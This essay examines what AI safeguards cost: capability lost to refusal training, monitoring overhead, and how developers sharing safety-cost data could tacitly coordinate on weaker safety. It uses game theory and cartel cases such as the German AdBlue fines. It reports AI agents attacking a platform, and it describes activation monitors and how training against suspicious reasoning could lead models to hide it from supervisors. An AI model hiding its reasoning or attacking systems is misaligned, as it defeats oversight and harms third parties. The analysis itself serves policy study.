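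Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.4% on the three tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful questions. Training on short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8% but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points to 32.5%. The model s1.1-32B was made from scored 40.8%, so the safety training removed all the accuracy gained from learning to reason. Training on long refusals lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions.

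The short-refusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, and the long version took about fifteen. Both costs would be negligible in a safety budget, so a rival that saw only the spending would not know that the short-refusal training did far more damage to the product.

The accuracy lost for a given gain in safety varied between models, though. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, a second model lost only 1 point from the long refusals. A third lost 8 points, and its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues interpret their results as an apparently unavoidable trade-off, but the third model fits that interpretation badly because it lost accuracy without becoming safer. The measured losses are also imprecise. One of the three tests, a 2024 maths competition, has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 30% that the long refusals caused there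 amounts to three questions.

Researchers disagree on whether the tax must exist. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it so that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. The survey cites earlier work that found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and concludes that the known remedies reduce the tax but do not quite eliminate it. The formula above, however, allows a tax of zero. An earlier study of the same long refusals found gains on some reasoning tests, but Huang and colleagues failed to reproduce them.

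Much of the later work tries to reduce the measured capability loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, including better training sets and a method that freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and then rewards the model for results that a program can check.

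The 31-point loss is a warning to frontier developers about one crude training method, but a poor estimate of their own losses. Huang and colleagues deliberately simplified the process, doing all the reasoning training first and all the safety training afterwards. They note that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model inspired their set-up, described its second stage of training as improving harmlessness and reasoning at the same time.

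### Monitoring, delay and methods not used

Monitoring models also takes computing power. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI afterwards widened its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. It puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing that OpenAI monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. For the public release of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI extended monitoring to every request in which the model uses tools, and described the computing overhead only as "significant".

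OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* gives an earlier figure, reporting that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. Taking 16% of the total is equivalent to adding 19% to the other 84%, so most of the apparent gap between 16% and 20% comes from measuring against different baselines. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the 16% figure covers everything in a launch, while the 20% figure covers only what OpenAI monitors. If a company monitored a quarter of its inference at an overhead of 20%, its total inference compute would rise by 5%.

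The delay a safeguard causes is harder to express as a percentage. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that a safeguard that reasons through a written policy can take a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI therefore lets small, fast classifiers decide which content needs the slow review. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that also surveys how developers screen their traffic, OpenAI sometimes runs the review alongside the answer instead of before it. The customer then waits less but may read something harmful before the check finishes, a risk that a test of speed alone would miss.

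A bigger model doesn't always make a better safeguard. OpenAI tested two versions of its safeguard, one about six times the size of the other, on a standard set of moderation examples. Both scored 82.9% on a measure that penalises missed harms and false alarms. A developer that used the larger model for this task would pay more for no visible gain, and its high capability cost would reflect its engineering more than its caution.

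Other delays happen before a model reaches customers. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training on models meant for release, and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure, so an outsider could only guess at one. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a year, a two-week delay would cost about $19 million in sales, or less if customers bought later instead.

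Lost capability is hardest to measure when the safeguard is a decision not to use some kind of training. Many reasoning models write out their thinking, which supervisors can read for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model for suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning, so a careful developer might avoid that kind of training and accept a weaker model. To measure exactly how much capability it gave up, the developer would have to train the model both ways, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

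Smaller experiments give some indication of the capability cost. Researchers call a model monitorable if its written reasoning lets an observer follow what it is doing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined whether models become more monitorable as they become more capable during training that rewards them when a program confirms their answers. The link was weak and inconsistent. In a small, compressed version of DeepSeek's R1, monitorability rose with ability in maths but often fell with it in other fields. In another small model, Qwen3-4B, it fell in maths and rose in coding. One version of the compressed R1, trained on following instructions, was highly monitorable but performed substantially worse on its tasks.

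These results don't show that keeping reasoning readable reduces capability by a fixed amount. Readability sometimes came with no loss of capability and once came with a large one. Both models are also tiny compared with those frontier developers sell, so a developer that cited the study as a measure of the capability it loses through its own restraint would be guessing.

### From an overhead to a price and a margin

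The percentage of computing power a safeguard uses becomes commercially interesting when someone converts it into money. Alder, for example, charges an average of one cent per request and spends 0.05 cents of it on filters. If a request averages 1,000 tokens, Alder earns $10 per million tokens and spends 50 cents of that on filters. If answering the requests costs another $4 per million tokens, the filters add 12.5% to that cost.

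Without filters, Alder would keep $6 of every $10, a margin of 60%. With them it keeps $5.50, or 55%. In general, the margin falls by the overhead multiplied by the ratio of cost to price, which here is 12.5% × 0.4 = 5 percentage points. The table applies the same calculation to the published overheads, as if each were Alder's.

| Safeguard overhead | Cost per million tokens | Margin at a price of $10 | Price needed for a 60% margin |
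|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | 60.0% | $10.00 |
| 1% (Anthropic's newer system) | $4.04 | 59.6% | $10.10 |
| 12.5% (Alder's own filters) | $4.50 | 55.0% | $11.25 |
| 23.7% (Anthropic's 2025 system) | $4.95 | 50.5% | $12.37 |

The same overhead reduces margins more for a seller with lower prices. If Birch also spends $4 per million tokens but charges only $5, its margin without filters is 20%. An overhead of 12.5% would halve that margin, and one of 23.7% would reduce it to 1%. Birch might therefore be much more tempted than Alder to drop an identical filter, even if both companies care equally about safety.

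In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that classifiers against biological weapons come "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some of Anthropic's models and cut into its margins. He notes that some other AI companies use such classifiers but not all do, and that nothing requires a company to keep them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its safeguards whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone kept them.

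Given Alder's other costs, a filter that made up 5% of total inference costs would cost 21 cents per million tokens. A company that removed it could lower its price by about 2% without earning less per token. That modest gain would be smaller still at the 1% that Anthropic reports for its newer system. Amodei doesn't say which models he means, so the two figures may describe different products or different versions of the classifier. Either way, cheaper safeguards weaken the dilemma, since a rival gains less by cheating.

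Cheaper safeguards also make a company look worse when it is judged by its safety spending. If Alder adopted a filter with a 1% overhead, its yearly filter costs would fall from $50 million to $4 million and its reported safety spending from $300 million to $254 million, though its customers might be just as well protected.

### What a method costs and what a company pays

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of a training recipe on a model that anyone can download. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment, and the result is ordinary scientific knowledge that contains no information about what any company charges, earns or plans. Alder's 12.5% figure, by contrast, depends on the company's chips and engineers, the mix of requests its customers send and how strict it has decided to be, so no outsider could reproduce it by running the same filter.

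A rival can use the cost of a safeguard to work out a developer's profit margin. Suppose Alder tells Birch privately that its filters cost 50 cents per million tokens and add 12.5% to the cost of answering. Birch can divide 50 cents by 12.5% to find that answering costs Alder $4 per million tokens without the filters, a figure Alder never mentioned. Adding the filters brings the cost to $4.50, and at Alder's public price of $10 that leaves a margin of 55%. Birch could not have worked this out from either of Alder's two figures alone.

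Refusal rates can also reveal commercially useful information. If the developer Alder said it would loosen its filter next spring because chemists kept complaining, its rival Birch would learn which customers were unhappy and how long it had to win them over before Alder's product improved. A published finding that a certain type of classifier refuses more chemistry questions would teach Birch something about classifiers in general, but would not give it that opportunity.

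Anthropic's published studies fall somewhere between the two. Sharma and colleagues worked at the company, used its models and drew on its customers' conversations, so their 23.7% gives some indication of what the safeguard would have cost Anthropic. But they calculated it for a particular set-up under stated assumptions, and Anthropic published it for everyone, including customers and regulators. Amodei's figure is closer to a company's real costs because it describes products on sale, but it is vague and equally public. If Anthropic broke the same 5% down by model, updated it every quarter and gave it only to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the information would be competitively sensitive in a way that the essay is not.

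Researchers can choose units that keep the two kinds of cost separate. For example, Cunningham and colleagues count the operations a probe needs, based on the size of an open model and not on Anthropic's spending. Any developer can multiply that count by its own cost per operation to get a dollar figure, which it needn't share. A company that wants to share a safeguard's design and some idea of its cost would reveal far less with such a count than with a line from its accounts.

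## How shared cost data could help firms settle on less safety

Birch needed only two of Alder's filter figures to work out Alder's profit margin. With a regular supply of such figures, it could also check whether Alder was keeping a promise. Economists usually study this use of information in pricing, where rivals agree to charge more and then watch one another for secret discounts. But firms also compete on safety quality, meaning how safe their products are. Downward coordination happens when rivals settle, by agreement or tacitly, on less safety than each would supply if it competed. This saves them money, much as a price rise brings money in. A developer departs from the arrangement by being more careful than the others expected.

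*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that firms that compete repeatedly can keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Exchanging cost data can make that retaliation quicker and more accurate.

### Why rivals might prefer less safety

The argument that shared cost data could reduce safety has five premises:

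1. Safety costs developers money or performance.
2. Some customers reward it by paying more or by switching to a safer supplier.
3. All the developers would earn more if they all cut safety together.
4. Each would earn more still if it alone kept safety high while the others cut.
5. Shared cost data would soon expose a developer that did this.

Suppose two rival developers, Alder and Birch, can each choose high or low safety. If both choose low safety, each earns a profit of $100 million a quarter (all figures here are invented). High safety costs a developer $40 million a quarter, but it also wins the developer customers worth $80 million a quarter from its rival if the rival has chosen low safety.

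| | Birch chooses low safety | Birch chooses high safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder chooses low safety** | Each earns 10 | Alder earns 2, Birch earns 14 |
| **Alder chooses high safety** | Alder earns 14, Birch earns 2 | Each earns 6 |

Alder does better with high safety whatever Birch chooses, because it earns 14 instead of 10 if Birch is lax and 6 instead of 2 if Birch is careful. The same is true of Birch, so if they compete, both choose high safety and earn 6. They would each earn 10 if they could trust one another to be lax.

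If the customers a developer wins by being safer are worth more to it than its safeguards cost, it gains by keeping them. A common understanding between rivals would then lead them to drop their safeguards. This is the reverse of Amodei's prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its safeguards.

### How soon a rival has to find out

Because Alder and Birch compete every quarter rather than once, each could punish the other for choosing high safety. They could therefore have an understanding that both keep safety low until one finds the other offering more, after which both compete on safety permanently.

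Let C be the profit each developer earns per quarter while both hold back, D the profit of a developer that stops holding back while its rival continues, and N the profit each earns under normal competition. The discount factor δ is the weight a firm gives to next quarter's profit, so at δ = 0.9 it values a dollar next quarter at 90 cents today. Let k be the number of quarters before the rival detects the change and responds.

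A firm that always holds back earns C every quarter, which is worth C/(1 − δ) today. A firm that breaks ranks earns D for k quarters and N from then on, which is worth

[D(1 − δᵏ) + Nδᵏ]/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as profitable when

δᵏ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The numerator is the quarterly gain from breaking ranks, and the denominator is that gain plus the quarterly loss once the rival has responded. With C = 10, D = 14 and N = 6, the fraction is 4/8, or 0.5. If Birch responds after one quarter, Alder will hold back as long as its δ is at least 0.5. If Birch takes four quarters, Alder's δ has to be at least 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. Shorter lags therefore let less patient firms hold back. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same pattern for two sellers fixing a price, whose δ must be at least (1/2)^(1/T) if they can change their prices only every T periods.

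Ordinary companies would meet these thresholds easily. A company that expects its investments to return 15% a year has a quarterly δ of about 0.966, and with that δ Alder would hold back even if Birch took nearly five years to respond. On these numbers, exchanging data to speed up detection would hardly matter.

Detection speed matters more when one firm may drive the other out of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues consider an industry in which, with probability ρ each period, one firm makes a breakthrough that does this. The firms then discount the future for that risk too, so δ(1 − ρ) replaces δ in the condition. The table gives the smallest δ at which Alder and Birch would hold back, with and without a 10% chance of such a breakthrough each quarter.

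| Quarters before the rival responds | Stable market | 10% chance of a breakthrough each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.92 | Impossible (above 1) |

A company with a δ of 0.966 would now hold back if its rival took four quarters to respond, but not if it took five. Annual safety reports might therefore be too slow to help firms coordinate on less safety in a fast-changing industry, because a rival could take up to a year to learn of a change and some months more to match it. A quarterly exchange of figures could be fast enough.

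When Anthropic temporarily transferred about 150 product engineers, a rival relying on published information would have found out almost five months late, while one receiving monthly staffing figures would have known within weeks. The second rival would still have needed time to move its own engineers, so sharing data shortens only part of the lag in responding.

Sharing plans could eliminate the lag. If Alder gave Birch its budget for the coming year, Birch could prepare a matching improvement and launch it on the same day. Then k would be zero and δᵏ would equal 1, so the condition would hold for any firm, however impatient, because neither firm could gain an advantage by improving safety.

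Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Alder expects Birch to compete on safety, its best response is to compete too, so normal competition is also a stable outcome. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory offers little guidance on which outcome an industry will reach.

### Telling a breach from bad luck

George Stigler was the first to treat the policing of a cartel as a problem of information. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), he argued that a member can profit from undercutting the others only until they find out and match the lower price. A cartel that detects cheating slowly has to keep its price close to the competitive level, so that cheating isn't worthwhile. By the same reasoning, AI developers that knew little about each other's safety work could agree on only a small cut in safety.

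Stigler noted that a seller can't easily hide a discount from its rivals if many customers get it. If each customer has a 1% chance of revealing it, rivals have a 63% chance of learning of a discount given to 100 customers and are almost certain to learn of one given to 1,000. Similarly, an AI developer that advertises a safer chatbot to millions of people also informs its competitors, but one that promises a bank stricter monitoring in a private contract may keep that secret for a long time. Shared cost data would therefore add most to what rivals know about large, confidential contracts.

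Stigler also pointed out that firms often cut prices indirectly, by changing something other than the price. Extra safety work for one customer could be such a cut, so firms that wanted to fix prices might watch safety spending even if they had no interest in reducing safety.

A seller that can't see a rival's discounts has to infer them from the customers it loses. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 30% of rounds. A player who loses 20 rounds out of 50 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 can be confident that the die is unfair. Stigler calculated how many extra sales a seller could take from one rival through secret discounts before the rival became suspicious. In a market with five sellers and 20 buyers, where each buyer has an 80% chance of returning to its usual supplier, the seller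 could gain about 19% of its average sales. With 400 buyers and a 95% chance of return, it could gain about 2%.

Cartels with poor information can also punish members that did nothing wrong. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), the members agree to restrict output but can see only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. If the price drops below an agreed trigger, they all return to normal competition for a fixed time. No member ever cheats in the model, and every member knows this, but these price wars still happen whenever demand is low enough. If the members skipped them, cheating would become profitable.

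A cartel that limited safety would face the same uncertainty. If Alder gained customers at Birch's expense, Birch wouldn't know whether they had left for a safer model, a cheaper one or a more capable one. Birch might start competing on safety again even though Alder had kept to the agreement, and both developers would lose the profit from their restraint. Quarterly figures on Alder's safety spending would reduce this risk, because Birch could check whether safety was a likely cause.

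Experiments support the emphasis on monitoring. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports that monitoring was a key factor in helping participants collude, while information about demand did not help and sometimes reduced cooperation. Participants also tended to punish with permanent rather than temporary price wars, as Alder and Birch do in the model. If the result carries over to AI, sharing a forecast of how much businesses will spend on AI would be less dangerous than sharing a table of each developer's safety budget.

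The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition officials, lists three things that coordinating firms need: a common understanding, a way to monitor it and a credible punishment. The effects of sharing cost information often depend on the circumstances, but sharing it can help firms tell a real change in a rival's costs from an attempt to undercut them. The note describes operational and technical information, including safety information, as generally lower risk if it is unrelated to the matters on which firms coordinate. The label "safety" alone is unlikely to put a safety budget in that category, because the budget is also a cost and a clue to product quality.

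Past spending and future budgets would help a cartel in different ways. *Communication and Market Sharing* distinguishes "hard" information about past conduct, which other firms can in principle verify, from "soft" statements of intention, which they can't. Hard information is useful for catching a developer that has broken the agreement. Soft information might help developers agree on a level of safety, though economists disagree about how much competitors can achieve through unverifiable statements.

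Developers could also lie. A firm that was secretly offering more safety would want to report low spending, so unaudited figures would be least reliable when a cartel needed them to detect cheating. But the OECD describes a 2022 model by Spector in which early, unverifiable sales reports help firms collude because reliable data arrive later. Unaudited quarterly safety figures could help developers collude in the same way if their audited year-end accounts were detailed enough to expose a false report.

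### Exchanging costs without a cartel

Sharing cost data can affect customers even if firms never coordinate, because each firm adjusts its output or prices to what it has learned. Economists have found that the effect depends on whether firms compete by choosing how much to sell (Cournot competition) or by setting prices (Bertrand competition).

Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, studied firms that choose quantities and face a straight-line demand curve. He found that sharing cost data raises the firms' expected profits and the expected benefit to society as a whole, because production shifts toward lower-cost firms. But customers are worse off on average because total output varies less.

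Customers gain when output varies because they benefit more from a high-output period than they lose in a low-output one. Suppose the price of a product falls by $1 for each extra unit sold. The customers' total gain, after subtracting what they pay, is then half the square of the quantity. If firms always sell 40 units, that gain is $800. If they sell 30 units half the time and 50 the other half, the gains are $450 and $1,250, an average of $850. Firms that know one another's costs avoid more of these swings, so customers lose some of the extra $50.

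Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found that two firms always do better by sharing what they know about their own costs if they compete on quantity, and by concealing it if they compete on price. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) explain that price-setting firms conceal their costs so that their prices will move together less. A firm with low costs wants to undercut its rival and win more customers, but a rival that knows about the low costs will probably cut its own price too.

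Competition between frontier developers has features of both price and quantity competition. Developers post prices, which suggests that each would want to hide its costs. A group that voluntarily shared them anyway would presumably expect some other benefit, which might be real help with safety or weaker competition. But developers also have to obtain chips well in advance, and the number of chips limits how much they can sell, which is closer to competing on quantity.

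Shapiro and Gal-Or's results apply better to the cost of running a safeguard than to a safety budget. The firms in their models are uncertain about costs they did not choose, much as Alder's filtering cost per token depends on its chips and its customers' requests. A company chooses its safety budget, so sharing it discloses a decision the company could change in response to what its rivals share.

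Private exchanges of budgets could lower safety spending even without punishment. If Alder learns that it is outspending Birch, it can cut back, and its customers may never notice. Birch would gain few sales by catching up, because customers can't see the figures, so the commercial pressure is mostly downward. If both companies published their budgets, customers could compare them, and Birch would have a commercial reason to spend more.

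### What happened to concrete prices in Denmark

Publishing data for customers doesn't always help them. Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete used to post list prices and then give customers large confidential discounts. In October 1993 Denmark's Competition Council decided to collect actual invoice prices for two grades of concrete and publish each firm's figures, hoping that builders would shop around and force prices down.

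Instead, the average prices of the two grades rose by 15 to 20% within a year, while inflation was only 1 to 2% (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*). The Council had sampled 18 plants in three regions and published each plant's list price, average price and average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months late.

The clearest evidence comes from four plants around Aarhus, Denmark. Their prices changed little between January and April 1994, then rose by 20 to 25% between April and July. The Council had released its January figures on 8 April and its April figures on 5 July, so by July the firms had reliable information on two quarters of each other's discounts. The plants' prices had varied by up to 30% around their average, but the biggest discounts disappeared, and by the end prices varied by only 2 to 4%.

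Albaek and colleagues considered whether rising demand could explain the increase. Danish concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, when the industry produced over 50% more than in 1994, its plants used only about 41% of capacity. Wages and energy prices barely changed, and the price of cement, the main raw material, fell. They concluded that the published figures had probably allowed firms to compete less intensely.

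The researchers acknowledged that prices might have risen anyway, because they had no data from regions where the Council hadn't published prices, and the Council refused them its figures from before January 1994. Prices went up much less in the other two regions, which the researchers attributed to differences in the local markets. This is plausible, because the Council had sampled only half the plants in Copenhagen and those in Northern Jutland were far apart. But the strongest evidence comes from one city over less than two years.

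The Council stopped publishing prices for concrete in December 1996. It accepted that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had risen. Albaek and colleagues cite two studies of American railways that also found higher freight rates after Congress required the disclosure of contract terms. But more information doesn't always reduce competition. The OECD describes a study of Australian petrol stations in which profit margins rose after one company lost access to a price-sharing service that its rivals still used. Competition had been stronger when all the companies had access.

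The Danish case is a weak guide to AI safety. Firms shared prices, not costs or quality, and an official body checked the figures against invoices. Concrete of a given grade is the same whoever makes it, and lorries can carry it only about 20 miles, so each customer had few suppliers. Danish builders already knew what they were paying, while AI customers usually don't know how much a developer spends on protecting them. Publishing safety figures might therefore give AI customers more useful information than the Council gave builders, though it would also help rivals watch each other.

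### Where AI fits the argument and where it doesn't

Customers are probably willing to reward some safeguards and not others. A business that lets an AI agent edit its files wants protection against an agent that deletes them. It gains little from a filter that stops strangers from asking how to make a biological weapon, and it may be annoyed if the filter blocks a legitimate question. Developers may therefore compete on the safeguards customers want and be tempted to drop the others.

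To test how much this matters in the invented example, let c be the cost of high safety to a developer and s the profit from the customers it wins when its rival is lax. If s is greater than c, the fraction (D − C)/(D − N) equals 1 − c/s. The table gives the results for a one-quarter lag.

| Cost of high safety (c) | Profit from customers won (s) | What each developer does if it competes | Smallest δ for downward coordination |
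|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Cuts safety | Coordination unnecessary |
| 4 | 5 | Keeps safety high | 0.20 |
| 4 | 8 | Keeps safety high | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 8 | Keeps safety high | 0.94 |

Where the reward for safety is smaller than its cost, as in the first row, each developer cuts safety without needing a cartel, so a ban on sharing data would not protect the public. Amodei's biological-weapons classifiers may belong here, since some companies don't use them. Coordinating to cut safety is easiest when the reward is slightly larger than the cost, because a developer then gains little by keeping its safety measures when rivals cut theirs.

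Cheaper safeguards make it harder for developers to coordinate on less safety. In the last row, each developer would save only 0.5 a quarter if both cut safety, but could gain 7.5 by keeping its safeguards while the other cut back. Improvements like Anthropic's cheaper classifiers may therefore do more to prevent such coordination than restrictions on sharing cost data.

The developers also might not all gain from cutting safety together. A serious accident at one company could frighten customers away from the others or lead governments to impose costly rules on everyone. If the expected cost of such accidents reduced each developer's profit under low safety from 10 to 5, both would prefer normal competition, where each earns 6. Developers that worry mainly about the next few quarters might ignore this risk, because most of the accidents would happen later.

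Developers would also struggle to agree on how much safety to offer. Ivaldi and colleagues note that when products differ, firms may not know whether an understanding requires them only to avoid price cuts or also to avoid improving quality. Safety has no single unit, so an understanding to do less could mean fewer researchers, shorter tests or looser filters. A simple number would be easier to settle on. If developers came to regard 5% of computing power as the normal amount to devote to safety, that figure could become a ceiling without any of them promising anything.

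But such a number would be a poor way to police the understanding. Birch could mistake Alder's broader way of counting for a breach, or miss a real breach if Alder had switched to a better and cheaper filter. Direct measures of protection, such as the share of attacks a filter stops, would be more useful to a cartel, but rivals might be able to measure those themselves.

Differences between developers make coordination even harder. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, a firm with a better product gains more than its rivals from breaking a collusive understanding and has less to fear from their retaliation. A developer that had built its reputation on safety would be in that position, since customers would believe its claims more readily. Breakthroughs also make any such understanding less likely to last, and Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should worry less about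 collusion in industries driven by innovation.

Some features of the AI industry increase the risk, however. Coordination is easier among few firms. In Ivaldi and colleagues' model of price-fixing, with a one-period lag, collusion lasts only if δ, the weight firms give to future profits, is at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five. The high cost of entry also keeps out newcomers that might offer customers more safety.

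Rapid growth also makes coordination easier to sustain, as long as it doesn't attract new competitors, because firms that deviate now risk losing larger profits later. If profits grow by 10% a quarter, the condition uses 1.1 × δ in place of δ. That almost cancels the effect of a 10% chance of a breakthrough each quarter, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. The pace of innovation in AI therefore protects less against downward coordination than it first appears to.

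The size of the market doesn't affect the condition, because multiplying every profit by 1,000 leaves the fraction (D − C)/(D − N) unchanged. It does affect the consequences of coordination. Builders pay too much if concrete makers coordinate, but if AI developers coordinate on weaker protection against cyberattacks, the victims may include people who never bought anything from them and whose losses don't appear in either company's profits.

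## Cases in which rivals agreed to hold back on quality

In at least three cases, competition authorities have accused vehicle makers of coordinating over the equipment that cleans exhaust gases. These are the closest precedents for a case against AI developers that agreed on weaker safeguards, because exhaust fumes, like cyberattacks, can harm people who bought nothing from the company responsible. Each time, the authorities objected to a mixture of agreements and information exchange. Developers who want to compare costs need to know whether the agreements or the exchange of information caused the harm.

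### Small tanks in German diesel cars

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Injecting AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust can remove most of these gases. Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* puts the reduction at 90%. The car carries its AdBlue in a separate tank, which someone has to refill.

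Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed AdBlue systems for cleaning diesel exhaust at technical meetings. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission found that they had coordinated illegally from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014. *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from the head of the Commission's competition department, describes how they coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged information about how much AdBlue they assumed an average car in Europe would use.

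The distance a car can travel between AdBlue refills is the size of its tank divided by its consumption. Suppose the carmakers agree on a 16-litre tank and a distance of 16,000 km (these figures are invented). A car can then use only 1 litre of AdBlue per 1,000 km. Injecting more removes more nitrogen oxides, up to a point, so a carmaker that wanted cleaner exhaust might prefer 1.5 litres. But its tank would then run dry after about 10,700 km, and it would need a 24-litre tank to keep to the agreed distance. Fixing the tank and the distance would therefore also limit how much the carmakers cleaned their exhaust, even if they never mentioned exhaust gases.

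The exchange of information about consumption had a different effect, because the carmakers learned each other's assumptions and so knew roughly how clean their rivals' future cars would be. Anyone can measure the tank of a car already on sale, but a rival can't easily find out how much AdBlue a company plans to use in a model still in development. According to DieselNet, the Commission found that the agreement on tanks and the common understanding on consumption "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on cleaning beyond the legal requirements. The two AI developers in the earlier example removed a similar uncertainty when they disclosed next year's safety budgets.

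Each carmaker was free to build cars that only just met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, but it was illegal to make sure that the others would not do much better. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that all five brands had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required but avoided competing on it, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers 875 million for restricting competition*. She described the case as legitimate technical cooperation that went wrong.

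The Commission did not have to show that any manufacturer's cars had become dirtier. Its competition department described the conduct as "by its very nature capable of restricting competition". BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* says that the company always designed its tanks and ranges to be well above the agreed dimensions, that it fitted two tanks in most vehicles, and that the Commission recognised this in its decision. BMW has an interest in presenting the case this way, but if its account is accurate, a company can pay a large fine for agreeing to a limit that it then exceeded.

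The Commission's summary of the infringement doesn't include monetary costs. The AdBlue consumption figure was a physical quantity, and it resembles a safeguard's capability cost more than a safety budget because it measures how much of a resource the safeguard uses as the product runs. Counting the arithmetic operations a filter uses hides a developer's profit margin, but the AdBlue figures suggest that the count could still reveal how much protection the developer plans to offer. The way the carmakers shared data also mattered, since the competition department saw no reason to pursue their talks about a refill network as long as they shared data on expected demand only in anonymised and aggregated form.

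The fines totalled €875,189,000. Volkswagen's share was €502 million and BMW's €373 million, according to Autocar Professional's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*. Daimler would have owed €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. An AI developer that agreed with rivals to do less for safety would face the same risk, since any of them could avoid a fine by confessing first.

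Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* reports that the Commission also took 20% off the carmakers' fines because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, without price-fixing or sharing out customers. Without this reduction, the fines would have been about €1.09 billion, assuming the Commission applied it before its other discounts. Future offenders can't count on the same reduction, because the legal question is no longer new.

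The original charges were broader than the final decision. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, the formal charges of April 2019 alleged collusion dating back to 2006 in meetings known as the "circles of five", and also covered particle filters for petrol cars. Ashurst reports that the Commission dropped the petrol charge because it considered the evidence insufficient. All three groups then acknowledged their involvement and settled, so no court had to decide which engineering discussions were permissible.

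### The American decree of 1969

Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the federal government had urged American carmakers to develop anti-pollution devices jointly. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had used their cooperation to hold the devices back since at least 1953.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981), a later appeal in the same case, lists the agreements that the government alleged. The carmakers had allegedly agreed to develop pollution controls without competing, to install them only on a date they all accepted, and on three occasions to postpone that date. They had also allegedly agreed to assess outsiders' patents together and to limit publicity about their research. States that sued afterwards contended that the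 carmakers could have fitted a system to control fumes from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, from the 1960 models onwards, but waited until 1961 in California and 1963 in the rest of the country.

The exchange of information had a separate legal basis, a 1955 patent-sharing agreement in which the carmakers promised to give one another "all technical data and other information" about the devices it covered. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 1973) quotes this clause and describes a further understanding that no company would publish its results or offer a finished device to the public without the others' consent. The judge wrote that the patent-sharing agreement was not illegal in itself, which suggests that the harm, if any, came mostly from giving every company a veto over the others' products.

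The Justice Department thought the information did harm too. It argued that carmakers had little reason to compete on pollution control, because the average buyer would not pay more for a cleaner car. They might still compete to invent a better device, because a company that did so could persuade regulators to adopt a standard its rivals couldn't meet, and then charge them for licences. But if the companies knew about one another's progress, each could see that nobody was about to succeed and slow its own research to the pace of the "laggard". The Ninth Circuit described this theory without approving or rejecting it.

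The carmakers knew a good deal about one another's plans. An attachment to the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) lists the reports they exchanged, including papers on emission controls for 1970 cars that American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each presented on 17 December 1968. General Motors called its paper a summary of "proposed" systems. The government sued a few weeks after these presentations.

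No court decided whether the carmakers had broken the law. A grand jury had already investigated them for 18 months without issuing an indictment, according to the US District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969). After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled on 29 October 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. The carmakers admitted nothing but agreed to stop restricting the development and installation of pollution controls. They also agreed to stop exchanging "restricted information" for ten years, meaning unpublished, confidential information about applied research on the devices or about making, selling and installing them. They could still share basic research, test methods and anything already public.

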